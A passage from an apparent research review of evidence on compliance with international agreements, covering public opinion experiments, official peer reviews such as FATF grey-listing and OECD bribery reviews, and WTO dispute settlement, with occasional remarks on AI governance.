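Some read no argument against restrictions. Others read one of three, chosen at random: that restrictions would break trade agreements and Europe would sue at the WTO, that they would destroy jobs in construction, or that they would do more harm than good. The president then imposed the restrictions. Of those who had read no counter-argument, 68.8 per cent approved, compared with 58.0 per cent of those who had read about the trade agreements.

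The agreements had a clear effect only on people with no opinion about free trade. Supporters of free trade mostly disliked the restrictions already, and protectionists did not much mind that they were illegal. Public opinion is therefore least likely to hold a government to an agreement on the subjects that divide voters most. Voters probably have less fixed views on technical questions, such as how much computing power a company may use to train an AI system, so news of a breach might influence more of them. But none of these experiments dealt with AI, and voters' views could quickly become fixed once the debate involved jobs or national security.

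The main experiment mentioned a broken promise and a lawsuit together, so it could not show which one people minded. In a follow-up, Chaudoin presented each reason separately. The risk of foreign retaliation and a dislike of breaking the law both moved opinion more than the inconsistency of breaking a promise did. Binding dispute settlement may therefore have an advantage with the public, because a ruling states that a government has broken the law and may authorise retaliation.

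Chaudoin also points to a real case, in which the International Criminal Court began proceedings in 2011 against six Kenyans, from both main political camps, over violence after the 2007 election. Kenya's promise to the court was the same in the Nyanza and Central regions, but in a January 2012 poll, 82 per cent of people in Nyanza were happy with the court's pursuit of the suspects, compared with 44 per cent in Central, where some of the accused were popular.

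### When criticism backfires

Rochelle Terman, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, says in UChicago News' *When does shaming work* that foreign criticism often provokes resistance and worsens human rights practices. She first developed the argument in her dissertation, *Backlash* (Terman, 2016), and has since supported it with statistics from many countries, survey experiments and a case study. In Public Seminar, she argues that criticism from friends and allies is more credible and works better, but that governments are reluctant to criticise their friends. They criticise rivals freely, and rivals often respond with defiance, so criticism is most common where it is least likely to work.

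Nationalism seems to be part of the reason. New Security Beat, a blog on the environment and security, reports an experiment in which people responded to foreign criticism of their country's climate record. Strong nationalists were less inclined than others to express regret. Some dismissed the critic as having hidden motives, while others wanted their country to continue the criticized conduct.

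Governments can exploit such feelings, which may be why Chinese state media choose to report some foreign criticism of human rights. An experiment on women's rights with Chinese citizens suggests that such criticism can make people more satisfied with their government, because they see it as an attack on the nation's standing.

Tingley and Tomz found that criticism lowered approval even among Republicans and that its source hardly mattered. This conflicts with the findings above less than it appears to, partly because the studies used different critics. Tingley and Tomz's "countries that were not US allies" could be Switzerland or Ireland, which respondents have little reason to resent, whereas Terman is mainly concerned with rivals. Americans might well have reacted differently if the critic had been China.

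The experiments also differed in what was being criticised. Participants in the Paris experiments knew that their own government had promised a specific cut, so foreigners were asking it to keep its word. Criticism of how a country treats women or prisoners can sound like a judgement on its whole culture. Whether a government has made a promise may matter even when the subject is less sensitive. In an experiment on a proposed ban on explosive weapons, which the respondents' country had not yet joined, praise from abroad increased support for joining but shaming did not.

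Studies of backlash also often measure a different outcome. A voter can think less of a government's climate policy and still want the government to reject foreign criticism. Approval can fall on average while a nationalist minority becomes angrier, and a government that depends on that minority may do what it wants. To show which explanation matters most, a single experiment would need to vary the critic, the subject of the criticism and whether the government had made a promise.

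Peer review is partly protected from backlash, because a government will find it harder to portray a critical report as an attack by its rivals when they face the same review. The protection is weaker in the UN's human rights review, where everyone can see which recommendations came from a government's rivals.

### How officials judge the reviews they take part in

Diplomats and civil servants read these reports even if voters do not. Researchers at Maastricht University surveyed and interviewed participants in several reviews, including some run by the UN, the OECD, the WTO and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. The project's reasoning, set out by Conzelmann, Carraro and colleagues in *The Authority of Peer Reviews Among States*, is that a review that cannot compel anyone needs participants to regard its aims, procedures and results as legitimate.

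The most detailed results concern corruption. *The authority of peer reviews among states in the global governance of corruption* (Jongen 2018) compared the OECD's Working Group on Bribery with two other reviews. The Council of Europe's review, known as GRECO, had 49 members. The UN's review covered 183 states and was much gentler, since country visits were optional and the reviewed state could block its own report. Jongen sent a questionnaire to 558 national experts, diplomats and secretariat staff in 2015, received 272 replies and also drew on 45 interviews. The scores below run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

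| Average score | OECD bribery group | GRECO | UN review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review is a suitable tool | 3.46 | 3.34 | 3.35 |
| Freedom from political bias | 2.44 | 2.97 | 2.60 |
| Creates pressure from other governments | 2.92 | 2.69 | 2.30 |
| Creates public pressure | 2.61 | 2.61 | 2.10 |
| Gives an accurate picture of each country | 2.96 | 3.07 | 2.68 |
| Identifies needs for technical help | 2.44 | 2.34 | 2.85 |
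| Helps participants learn | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.91 |

The high scores in the top row mean little, because people who work on peer reviews can be expected to believe in them. The differences between the columns are more informative, since all three groups had the same reason to give high scores. These differences broadly match the groups' rules. In the OECD group and GRECO, delegates discuss each country's report together and question its representatives. The UN group never discusses individual reports, and one official said of its meetings that "no pressure is exerted at all".

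Even so, differences between reviews account for only about 12 per cent of the variation in officials' scores for pressure from other governments, so officials in the same review often disagreed with one another.

The OECD group scored highest for pressure from other governments and lowest for freedom from bias. Delegates told Jongen that friendly states protected each other from awkward recommendations, and several admitted doing it themselves. But delegates whose own countries had received a tough recommendation made sure that others did not escape one. *A double-edged sword* (Carraro, Conzelmann and Vanhoonacker-Kormoss, 2017) finds a similar combination in the UN's human rights review, which puts real pressure on governments but often strikes participants as unfair to certain groups of states. Participants value the UN's committees of human rights experts more for accuracy and for what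 states learn from them. Pressure and perceived bias need not go together, since GRECO came close to the OECD group on pressure and had the best score of the three for freedom from bias.

Officials' average trust in one another was almost the same in all three groups (2.84 in the OECD group, 2.92 in GRECO and 2.93 in the UN review), although Jongen had expected more trust in the smaller ones. Size mattered in another way, because delegates to the larger UN review disagreed about its purpose. Several western European delegates thought it should put pressure on states that fell short, while delegates from some other regions wanted it only to help states learn. A review with worldwide membership may have to settle that disagreement before it can criticise states effectively.

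Carraro, Conzelmann and Jongen, in *Fears of peers?*, compared five reviews to find out why some created more pressure than others. The design of the review and the participants' willingness to accept pressure explained the differences best. The subject of the review, the organisation running it and the participants' expertise did not explain them. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to copy the method in a new field such as AI, though five reviews are very few to generalise from. Conzelmann (2022) attributes the weakness of the European Union's review of the rule of law partly to one feature of its design, the lack of clear recommendations that other governments and the public could press individual countries to follow.

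Climate officials are also optimistic about public comparison. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act* reports a survey of more than 800 diplomats and scientific experts who had registered for UN climate conferences. About 77 per cent supported using the Paris Agreement's reporting system to compare countries' efforts, and 57 per cent expected naming and shaming to have a substantial effect. They know far more about how their governments work than students in Magdeburg do. But many of them have spent years building the Paris system, so their forecast is weaker evidence than a measured change in conduct.

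Asking officials to make a choice avoids part of this problem. Researchers described hypothetical agreements to 95 senior American policy figures, who were less willing to join when the United States was more likely to break the agreement later. Formal enforcement did not explain their reluctance. This finding is relevant to Guzman's theory that states avoid binding panels because losing would damage their reputation. Some policymakers apparently dislike making a promise they may break, even when no panel would ever rule on it.

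The economists Matteo Fiorini and Bernard Hoekman, the trade lawyer Petros Mavroidis and their co-authors surveyed WTO insiders about binding dispute settlement around the time that the Appellate Body stopped working. They found broad support for the system's basic design, including the right of appeal, and a common view that it needed reform. The American veto on new judges shut down the Appellate Body despite this support.

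## Statistical studies of peer review

Surveys and experiments can suggest why a review might work, but researchers have to look at what governments, banks and firms did afterwards to find out whether it does. FATF's grey list has been studied most, because the listing dates are public and banks report their cross-border lending every quarter. The usual theory is that a public warning drives money away and the government then changes its laws to win it back.

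### Whether listing changes the law

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found support for both parts of this theory. Listing significantly increased the number of states that made terrorist financing a crime, and international banks moved money out of listed countries. Cross-border bank lending to listed countries fell by about 15 per cent in a sample of 39 countries, ten of them listed by FATF, between 2010 and 2015.

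Grey-listing plausibly leads countries to pass laws, but this effect is hard to separate from selection. FATF lists countries partly because their laws are weak, so listed countries have more laws left to pass than most others. Grey-listed governments have also promised to follow an action plan, and some governments that make such a promise might have passed the laws without being listed.

The evidence about banks is weaker. Researchers who repeated the calculation found that gaps in the economic data had limited the original to 656 quarterly observations. When they left out the economic controls, which had made little difference, they could use 2,680. The estimated fall in lending then shrank to 2 or 3 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance. They also tried a newer method, designed for cases where countries join a list at different times, and again found no clear effect on bank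 lending, other investment or World Bank aid. But its range of uncertainty for bank lending runs from a fall of 35 per cent to a rise of 26 per cent, so it doesn't rule out Morse's figure.

The same researchers interviewed people who help banks screen customers and learned that FATF's list is one of many. The US State Department alone names 79 jurisdictions as major money laundering countries, according to *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments* (2024). Large banks also buy detailed information about individual clients, which is more informative than a country's status. The Institute for Financial Integrity wants banks to take the lists into account, but even it advises them to read the underlying evaluations rather than rely on listing alone.

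Governments may still fear the list, and one official compared the prospect of a listing to "a gun to the head". A government with this fear may pass laws to stay off the list whether or not banks would have reacted, so Morse could be right about the laws even if the financial penalty is small. The threat would presumably become less effective if governments came to think that listing did countries little harm.

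### Estimates of the financial cost

Many things besides a listing affect capital flows, including interest rates, commodity prices and credit ratings. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) accounted for these by starting with 2,842 possible control variables. They then used lasso, a machine learning method, to keep only those that best predicted either capital flows or listing.

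Kida and Paetzold estimated that listing lowers capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP, measured over the quarters just before and after the announcement. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $25 billion, that is $1.9 billion less foreign money each quarter. Only one in four developing countries had a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis. The estimate ranges from 4.8 to 8.2 per cent depending on how many quarters around the listing are included. They also saw money flowing out a few quarters before the announcement, perhaps because local investors expected the listing or because the country was already in trouble for other reasons.

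In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) used similar methods on newer data and found a much smaller fall of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They also looked for a sudden break in the quarter when FATF published its decision, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This is better evidence that the listing itself matters, because a country's underlying weaknesses rarely change so abruptly. Countries that left the list regained only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows.

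| Study | Sample | Comparison | Estimated effect of listing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse | 39 countries, 10 listed, 2010–2015 | Countries on and off the list, with economic controls | Bank lending down about 15% | Missing data removed most observations |
| Re-analysis of Morse | 135 countries, 47 listed | Countries on and off the list, without controls | Bank lending down 2–3%, possibly by chance | The newer method gives a very wide range |
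| Count of payments between banks | Countries on the SWIFT network, 2004–2014 | Before and after listing | Payments received down 7–10%, payments sent unchanged | Counts payments, not their value |
| Kida and Paetzold | 81 mostly developing countries, 28 listed, 2000–2017 | Quarters around listing and other quarters | Capital inflows down 7.6% of GDP | Listings make up only 0.7% of observations |
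| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86 countries, 45 listed, 2000–2024 | Quarters around listing, and a break at publication | Inflows down 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP | Misses money that moves through informal channels |

The list has also changed over time. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) reports that listing was associated with economic harm mainly between 2008 and 2015. From February 2016, FATF added only countries that had committed to a plan of action, and in later years some measures, such as the value of the stock market, tended to improve with listing. Investors may have begun to read a listing as a sign of coming reform. Overall, a moderate fall in inflows seems likely, at least in developing countries that depend on foreign banks, but the 7.6 per cent figure is probably too high as a general estimate.

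### Compliance on paper

None of these studies measured crime. Lagarda and Verastegui state that their results concern financial pressure and do not show that listing reduces money laundering.

There are good reasons to doubt that FATF's peer review reduces money laundering by much. *Estimating Money Launderings Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that about 96 per cent of states comply or largely comply with FATF's rule that money laundering must be a crime. Yet leaked records from HSBC's Swiss bank showed its staff helping clients hide 180.6 billion euros from tax authorities, and the Panama Papers revealed banks and law firms around the world routinely breaking the rules. These leaks don't show how common evasion is.

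Field experiments measure compliance more directly. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed firms that set up companies, asking for anonymity that international rules forbid. Many firms offered it. Mentioning FATF's rules in the email did not significantly change their behavior, and firms in rich countries were among the least compliant. Those countries had mostly passed the required laws, so a review of legislation would have missed the problem.

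FATF's main response was to add separate ratings for results. ACAMS Today's *Anti-Money Laundering Effectiveness Ratings* dates this change to the fourth round of evaluations. In 2022 FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that results remained much weaker. The ratings for results are still assessors' judgements. A country that convicts more launderers may have better police or more laundering, and nobody has a reliable count of how much laundering takes place.

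### Side effects on poorer countries and charities

Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* found only three places from the Global North on FATF's lists: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. Bulgaria and Monaco later came off the grey list, in October 2026. The small number of Global North listings doesn't alone prove bias, since poorer governments have fewer investigators and supervisors. But it fits poorly with the experiments on company formation, in which rich countries did badly.

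Poorer countries also seem to suffer more once FATF lists them. Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows fell mainly in emerging and developing economies, especially those most open to trade and foreign capital. Counts of SWIFT payments fit this pattern, since listed countries received fewer payments but sent about as many as before. Some of the missing payments may be wages that migrants send home or money for imports, but the data do not separate these from illicit transfers.

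After the attacks of September 2001, FATF adopted a recommendation that described non-profit organisations as particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists. Some governments cited it to justify tight controls on charities and campaign groups, and banks became wary of taking them as customers. FATF dropped the description in 2016 and revised the recommendation again in 2023 to discourage measures that disrupt legitimate charities.

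The harm to charities is well documented, mostly in case histories and surveys, but nobody has measured how much of it FATF causes. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, an American association, about two-thirds of US non-profits working abroad reported trouble with banks, such as delayed transfers. The survey had no comparison group, and American banks also worry about American sanctions, so it can't isolate FATF's effect.

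### Measuring bribery that firms will not admit

The OECD's reviews of foreign bribery have produced better evidence of changed conduct, although bribery is as secret as money laundering. The number of prosecutions is a misleading measure of bribery because it can rise when enforcement increases. Countries in the Anti-Bribery Convention brought 259 cases in 2005–2009 and 641 in 2010–2014, after reviewers had begun to examine whether governments enforced their laws. This increase does not show that the reviews made bribery worse.

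Asking firms directly about bribes misleads in the opposite direction. In a survey of foreign firms in Vietnam, the share of firms from member countries that refused to answer rose from 26 to 33 per cent after the tougher reviews started. Reported bribery could therefore have fallen even if no firm changed its conduct.

Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, avoided this problem by adding a list experiment to the same survey. Firms saw a list of things that companies do to speed up their registration, such as following instructions on a website or hiring a local law firm. Each firm reported only how many of the listed activities it had done. For half the firms, chosen at random, the list had one extra item, paying an informal charge. Firms with the longer list reported an average of 1.882 activities, and the others reported 1.629. The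 difference of 0.253 means that about 25 per cent of firms had paid a bribe, though nobody can tell which ones.

They then compared firms that registered before 2010, when the tougher reviews began, with firms that registered later.

| Share of firms that paid a bribe to register | Registered 2005–2009 | Registered from 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms from member countries | 30% | 22% | −8 points |
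| Firms from other countries | 21% | 27% | +6 points |

Member countries are richer and more democratic than most, which could explain a lasting difference between the two groups of firms but not a change in 2010. A general rise in Vietnamese corruption should have affected both groups. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes both influences and leaves a relative fall of 14 points, or 19.3 after Jensen and Malesky allowed for industry, firm size and other differences. This comparison is much stronger evidence than a count before and after the reviews.

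The estimate still assumes that, without the reviews, bribery by member firms would have changed as much as bribery by firms from other countries. In the model that gives 19.3 points, bribery by other firms rose by 14.4 points and bribery by member firms fell by about 5. Most of the estimated benefit is therefore a rise that member firms avoided. If the reviews encouraged other firms to bribe more, the estimate exaggerates the benefit.

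The question also covered only direct bribes, because hiring a middleman counted as harmless. In later work on Vietnam, Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) found that firms from countries that enforce the convention were more likely to hide bribes by subcontracting to local businesses.

### When bribery moves to other firms

Chapman and colleagues call the shift to outsiders "regulatory leakage". When member firms stop bribing, or avoid a corrupt country altogether, their rivals have a better chance of winning contracts and so more reason to bribe. The Duke Center for International Development says the rise in bribery among outsiders in Vietnam was large enough to offset the fall among members, but there is some doubt about that. About 59 per cent of the foreign investors came from member countries, so the unadjusted percentages in the table imply a slight fall in bribery overall, whereas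 the adjusted estimates imply a rise.

Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*, looked for the same pattern worldwide. They collected 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019 and kept the 658 that first came to light outside the firm's home country, so that vigorous prosecution at home could not inflate the count. They compared firms from countries that had entered the tougher reviews with firms from countries that had not.

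Bribery by firms from the reviewed countries fell, relative to bribery by firms from other countries, by 135 per cent of its earlier average. Bribery can't fall by more than 100 per cent, so part of that difference must be an increase among competitors from the other countries. Where the two groups seldom competed, the whole effect was a fall among the reviewed countries' firms, roughly equal to their earlier number of cases. Where they competed most, the other countries' firms added nearly twice as many cases as the reviewed countries' firms cut.

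The direction of these results is more believable than their size, because bribery is unlikely to have almost vanished anywhere. The worldwide record of cases includes only bribes that someone discovered, so a firm that learned to hide its payments would look honest. But the anonymous survey in one country has different faults, and in both sources member firms bribed less and competitors bribed more. When an agreement leaves out strong competitors, some of the conduct it restricts will probably shift to them.

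Part of the fall probably came from the risk of prosecution and part from concern for reputation. In Vietnam, bribery fell mainly among firms from the few countries that actively prosecuted it, while firms from countries with weak enforcement mostly avoided the general rise in bribery. Japanese and South Korean firms improved by 21 points relative to Taiwanese and Singaporean ones, although Japan and South Korea had hardly enforced the convention. An earlier round of OECD reviews, which focused on legislation, had no comparable effect in the worldwide data.

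### Friends, rivals and accepted recommendations

In the UN's human rights review, governments choose whom to criticise and how harshly. *The Relational Politics of Shaming* (2018), by Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten, analysed tens of thousands of the review's recommendations. Governments were more lenient towards their strategic partners than towards other states. But they were also more likely to accept a critical recommendation from a partner than a similar one from a state with weaker ties.

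Terman and Joshua Byun found in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2022) that politics also affects which subjects governments raise. Governments tended to press rivals on matters that threaten a regime's hold on power, such as political freedoms and abuses by the security forces, and to raise safer subjects with friends.

Both studies cover many reviews and compare recommendations on similar subjects, so the pattern is hard to attribute to a few diplomats' quarrels. Their main limitation is that they measure only what governments say to each other in Geneva, and a government can accept a recommendation without acting on it.

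Governments accept roughly three-quarters of the recommendations made in the review, a figure its supporters often cite. This overstates the review's effect, because governments choose what to accept and many recommendations would require very little action. The political scientist Edward McMahon sorted recommendations by the action they called for and found that governments accepted vague ones more readily than specific ones.

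Suppose a government receives 200 recommendations and accepts 150. Of those, 100 ask it to "continue its efforts" on something it already does. It carries out 20 of the other 50, but had planned 12 of those before the review. The acceptance rate is 75 per cent, but the review changed the government's conduct on only eight of the 200 recommendations, or 4 per cent. Counting the recommendations carried out would be more accurate, but it would still include the 12 already planned and would often rely on the government's own account.

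### Repeated reporting on torture

Under the UN Convention against Torture, governments report periodically to a committee of independent experts, who question them and publish recommendations. This is not strictly peer review, since the experts do not represent governments, but it has provided one of the few tests of whether repeated review matters. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons compared states' reporting records with ratings of how widespread torture was. They found less torture where governments had taken part repeatedly.

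Their explanation is that each report gives people inside the country an occasion to act. Campaign groups send the committee "shadow" reports, newspapers cover the hearing, and legislators take up the recommendations. A single report gives them little to work with, but at the next one they can ask whether the government kept its earlier promises.

However, governments that report regularly may already have been trying to stop torture, and statistical controls can only partly account for that. Torture is also hard to count, because a more open country may uncover more of it. The finding is encouraging for a weak procedure, but it needs to be supported by evidence from other treaties before anyone relies on it.

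### Conditions that recur

The best-supported condition for a successful review is that someone outside it acts on the findings. Both sets of data on bribery suggest that prosecutors and firms worried about their reputations do this. The evidence about banks is weaker, since researchers disagree about how strongly banks react to the grey list. Apart from the bribery prosecutions, these studies contain almost no evidence about courts.

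The evidence that clear standards make peer review more effective is good but indirect. FATF and the OECD both specify what a country's law must contain, and governments have passed such laws in both cases. The UN's human rights review collects hundreds of recommendations that vary in precision, and governments can accept many of them without changing their conduct. But the procedures also differ in other ways, and no study has varied only the clarity of the standard.

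The effect of independent information is harder to judge. OECD reviewers question companies and campaign groups as well as officials, and the torture committee reads shadow reports, but both processes also involve publicity and repeated questioning. The statistical evidence for repeated follow-up comes mainly from the torture convention. FATF also checks listed countries regularly, but it does so while threatening to keep those countries on the list, so its record can't show what follow-up would achieve without a penalty.

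## Statistical studies of dispute settlement

A panel can rule only if governments have accepted its authority, and most agreements do not require them to. Guzman found 20 compulsory procedures in a small sample of 100 treaties. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has since drawn 234 agreements at random from the same United Nations series, in four fields: economics (103), security (47), the environment (43) and human rights (41). In *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her 2016 book, she reports that about half have some kind of dispute clause. The share is under a third for environmental agreements and about twice as high for human rights agreements.

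The two counts are compatible, because Koremenos includes clauses that merely encourage friendly negotiations, while Guzman counted only those that oblige states to accept a third party's decision. Treaties on sea boundaries show how much this difference can change a count. Of the 186 that pairs of states signed between 1960 and 2008, 76 mention a way to settle disputes, but 56 of those name negotiation between the two states as the preferred method. Only the other 20, or 11 per cent of the total, mention a way to settle disputes without preferring negotiation.

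### Which agreements include a clause

Koremenos expects states to include dispute clauses where they are likely to need them. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) summarises her earlier test of this idea, which found that clauses were more common where states had an incentive to cheat, where they were uncertain, or where a government might later regret its own promise. Her example of the last problem is a 1973 investment treaty between France and Mauritius. Mauritius was poor and politically unstable, and wanted to bind its future governments so that foreigners would feel safe investing.

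This seems to contradict Guzman, who thinks states leave panels out of the agreements they are most likely to break. Part of the explanation may again be that Koremenos counts weaker clauses, since states that expect disputes could want some procedure for them but still refuse a compulsory one.

One group of her researchers inferred what problem each agreement addressed from its substantive goals and from background research, while a separate group recorded its procedural clauses. This separation is a clear strength because it makes the clauses less likely to have influenced the choice of problem, although inferring the problem still takes judgement. Her results can depend on how she combines her data. To test whether incomplete agreements rely more on arbitrators and courts, she scored each agreement's completeness from five features, including its length and precision. When she added the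 features up, completeness had almost no correlation with the use of arbitrators or courts (−0.03). When she used factor analysis, a method that weights features by how closely they vary together, the correlation was −0.45, as her theory predicts.

Penalties are less common than dispute clauses. *What's Left Out and Why?* (Koremenos 2012) found punishment provisions in 77 of the 234 agreements. They appear in 46 per cent of the economic agreements and 44 per cent of the human rights agreements, but in only 17 per cent of the security agreements and 9 per cent of the environmental ones. These figures are generous, since Koremenos counts a right to complain to the Security Council as a punishment provision. Only six agreements offer help to states that struggle to comply, which is surprising if Chayes and Chayes are right that lack of capacity causes much noncompliance.

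Koremenos argues that states sometimes leave punishment out of agreements on purpose because everyone already understands the threat. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, has no formal penalties, although the temptation to cheat is strong and the consequences could be terrible. She may be right about that treaty, but the argument is hard to test across many agreements, because the text alone doesn't show whether states had an unspoken understanding or could not agree on penalties.

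### How often governments use the WTO

Most statistical work on rulings concerns the WTO, whose members all accept the jurisdiction of its panels when they join. They filed 593 complaints between 1995 and 2019, about 24 a year. The ICJ, which can hear disputes on any subject, had received only 178 cases by 2020, after more than 70 years.

Since 2019, when the Appellate Body lost its quorum, WTO members have filed fewer than nine complaints a year on average. The number rose to 10 in 2024 and 13 in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). But *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026) notes that six of the 13 concerned the Trump administration's tariffs. Without them, 2025 would have had fewer complaints than 2024.

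Many complaints never reach a ruling, and researchers disagree about how many because they treat unfinished cases differently. Busch and Reinhardt (2000) report in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* that 43 per cent of WTO complaints led to a panel. Guzman objects that this figure treats recent complaints as if they had ended without a panel, when many had not had time to get one. His work with Simmons excludes recent complaints and finds a settlement rate of 35 to 40 per cent. Both figures are more than twenty years old.

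The WTO has issued more than 350 rulings. While the Appellate Body was functioning, governments appealed about two-thirds of panel reports. At the end of 2022, appeals in 25 disputes were pending because the Appellate Body had no judges, according to WTO (2023). Members have authorised retaliation in fewer than 5% of complaints.

### Settling under the threat of a ruling

The prospect of a ruling can influence governments even when few rulings are issued. Suppose an illegal tariff is worth 10 points to the government that imposes it. If another government complains, the first has an 80 per cent chance of losing the case, and defeat would do it 15 points of damage through retaliation and a worse reputation. The expected damage is 12 points, so the government does better to drop the tariff as soon as the complaint arrives, before any panel rules. If defeat did only 5 points of damage, the expected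 damage would be 4 points and the government would keep the tariff.

Busch and Reinhardt argue that bargaining of this kind can work even when an institution cannot enforce its rulings, and they apply the argument to both GATT and the WTO. Losers could veto GATT rulings, so the threat there must have come from something other than legal force, such as the embarrassment of a public finding.

The argument holds only if a ruling harms a government even when it goes on to comply. Otherwise the government would do best to litigate for as long as possible and drop the tariff at the final deadline, since the WTO does not penalise it for the years in between. Some governments probably do this. Colares, in *A theory of WTO adjudication*, found that complainants won roughly 90 per cent of disputes between 1995 and 2007, although each side should win about half if they settled the obvious cases and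 litigated only the doubtful ones. Colares rejects the standard explanations and argues that WTO adjudicators developed the rules in complainants' favour. A simpler explanation may be partly that respondents fight cases they expect to lose because the WTO does not penalise delay.

In *Estimating a Model of Settlement Bargaining in the World Trade Organization* (2015), Beshkar and Majbouri found that disputes involving developed countries were more likely to end in litigation. In disputes between a richer and a poorer country, litigation was more likely when the poorer one had complained. They base their explanation on the fact that governments normally settle trade disputes by changing policies rather than by paying cash.

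A settlement can also harm governments that took no part in it. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, by Kucik and Pelc, examines trade in individual products after all WTO disputes between 1995 and 2011. When the two sides settled early and in private, the complainant gained disproportionately more trade than other WTO members. This advantage disappeared after a public ruling, and it was smaller when other governments had joined the dispute as third parties. A high settlement rate may therefore partly reflect private deals at other members' expense.

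### What counts as compliance

Once a panel has ruled, researchers have to decide whether the loser complied. Suppose that 100 governments lose cases and respond as follows.

| Response to the ruling | Governments | Compliance rate if this and all rows above count |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the policy by the deadline | 55 | 55% |
| Changes it late | 15 | 70% |
| Passes a new law and declares the matter closed, but the winner disagrees | 15 | 85% |
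| Keeps the policy and compensates the winner | 5 | 90% |
| Does nothing | 10 | |

Two researchers using the same cases could report very different compliance rates for losing governments, one barely half and the other nine in ten. The result also depends on when they count. In the dispute over American meat labels, a researcher who accepted the American view of the revised rule would have recorded compliance in 2013. That entry would have needed changing to noncompliance after the second appeal in May 2015, and to late compliance after the repeal that December.

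Appeals to the empty Appellate Body distort the rate further, because a count of adopted rulings leaves those cases out. If 20 more governments lost, appealed and changed nothing, the strictest rate would remain 55 per cent, although only 55 of 120 losing governments had changed their policy on time. The official compliance rate could even rise as the system weakened, if the governments least willing to comply appealed.

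### The president and Congress

A government's general attitude to international law cannot fully explain its record of compliance, because the same trading partners resolve one dispute without trouble and delay compliance in another (Spilker 2012). Spilker argues that leaders would have little reason to delay if they usually complied because a ruling gave them political cover for reforms they already wanted, a motive some scholars have suggested.

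Brewster and Chilton's *Supplying Compliance* examines 37 WTO cases that the United States lost and identifies who in the American government had the power to fix each breach. Compliance was likely when the executive could act alone, for example by changing a regulation, and unlikely when it needed the cooperation of another branch, usually Congress. Whose action was needed was the most important factor in whether and when the United States complied, even after controlling for the characteristics of the complaining country and the political importance of the industry.

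The meat labels fit this pattern well. Officials could rewrite the details of the rule by the deadline, but only Congress could repeal the law that required the labels.

Still, 37 cases from one country is a small sample, and laws passed by Congress may have stronger support than regulations in ways that a measure of an industry's importance would miss. In the later *Veto Players and Compliance with International Law*, Chilton recalls that finding out what had happened after each loss was harder than expected, and calls the statistical tests basic. The result also may not apply to parliamentary systems, where the government usually controls the legislature. For the United States, though, it suggests that negotiators should prefer obligations that agencies can carry out under existing law.

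### Whether rulings increase trade

Researchers can use trade figures to measure the effect of a ruling without having to judge whether the losing government complied. If a ruling removes an illegal barrier, imports should rise, whatever that government says about its own conduct. Two well-known studies used this approach and reached different conclusions.

*What Is Litigation in the World Trade Organization Worth?* (Bechtel and Sattler, 2015) found that complainants' exports to the respondent in the disputed sectors rose by about 7.7 billion US dollars in the three years after a panel ruling. Third parties gained about as much as the complainants, which had borne most of the cost. *Do WTO disputes actually increase trade?* (Chaudoin, Kucik and Pelc) found no increase in the respondent's imports of the disputed products. It found effects only in narrow groups of disputes, depending on the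 outcome and the subject.

| | Bechtel and Sattler | Chaudoin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trade measured | Complainant's exports to the respondent | Respondent's total imports |
| Goods | Whole sectors | Specific products |
| Event | A panel ruling | Any dispute, then particular outcomes and subjects |
| Main comparison | Complainants and third parties | Products with and without a dispute |
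| Result | Large gain | No gain on average |

The first row could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a country imports 100 million dollars' worth of shoes, 20 million of it from the complainant. After the ruling, the complainant sells 30 million and other countries sell 70 million. The complainant's exports have risen by half, which Bechtel and Sattler would correctly record as a gain. Total imports have not changed, so Chaudoin and colleagues would correctly record no gain.

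The estimated effect of a ruling can also depend on how broadly a study defines the goods involved. Most disputes concern specific products, so Chaudoin and colleagues used the finest categories available for all the countries they studied, with yearly figures from 1995 to 2010, according to a draft quoted in *Do WTO Disputes Increase Trade?* (2013). A broad sector contains many goods that the ruling does not affect, and if trade in those goods was already growing, a study may attribute that growth to the ruling. The size of Bechtel and Sattler's estimate gives some reason to suspect that this happened. Spread evenly, 7.7 billion dollars over three years is about 2.6 billion a year, roughly three times what the WTO's arbitrators allowed Canada in the meat label dispute. Narrow categories, however, miss any wider benefit, for example if the respondent drops similar barriers on related goods.

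Averaging over all disputes also makes the effect of rulings look smaller. If a ruling against the respondent raised imports by 12 per cent, but only a third of disputes ended in such a ruling and nothing changed in the others, the average rise would be 4 per cent. A rise that small is hard to detect in trade figures that vary much more from year to year.

A third study, Shin and Ahn's *Trade Gains from Legal Rulings in the WTO Dispute Settlement System*, found that rulings against respondents increased complainants' trade, but that new exporters entered the market and reduced the complainants' share. This agrees with Bechtel and Sattler about who benefits. It fits less easily with the finding that total imports stay flat, unless the effect is limited to cases that complainants win.

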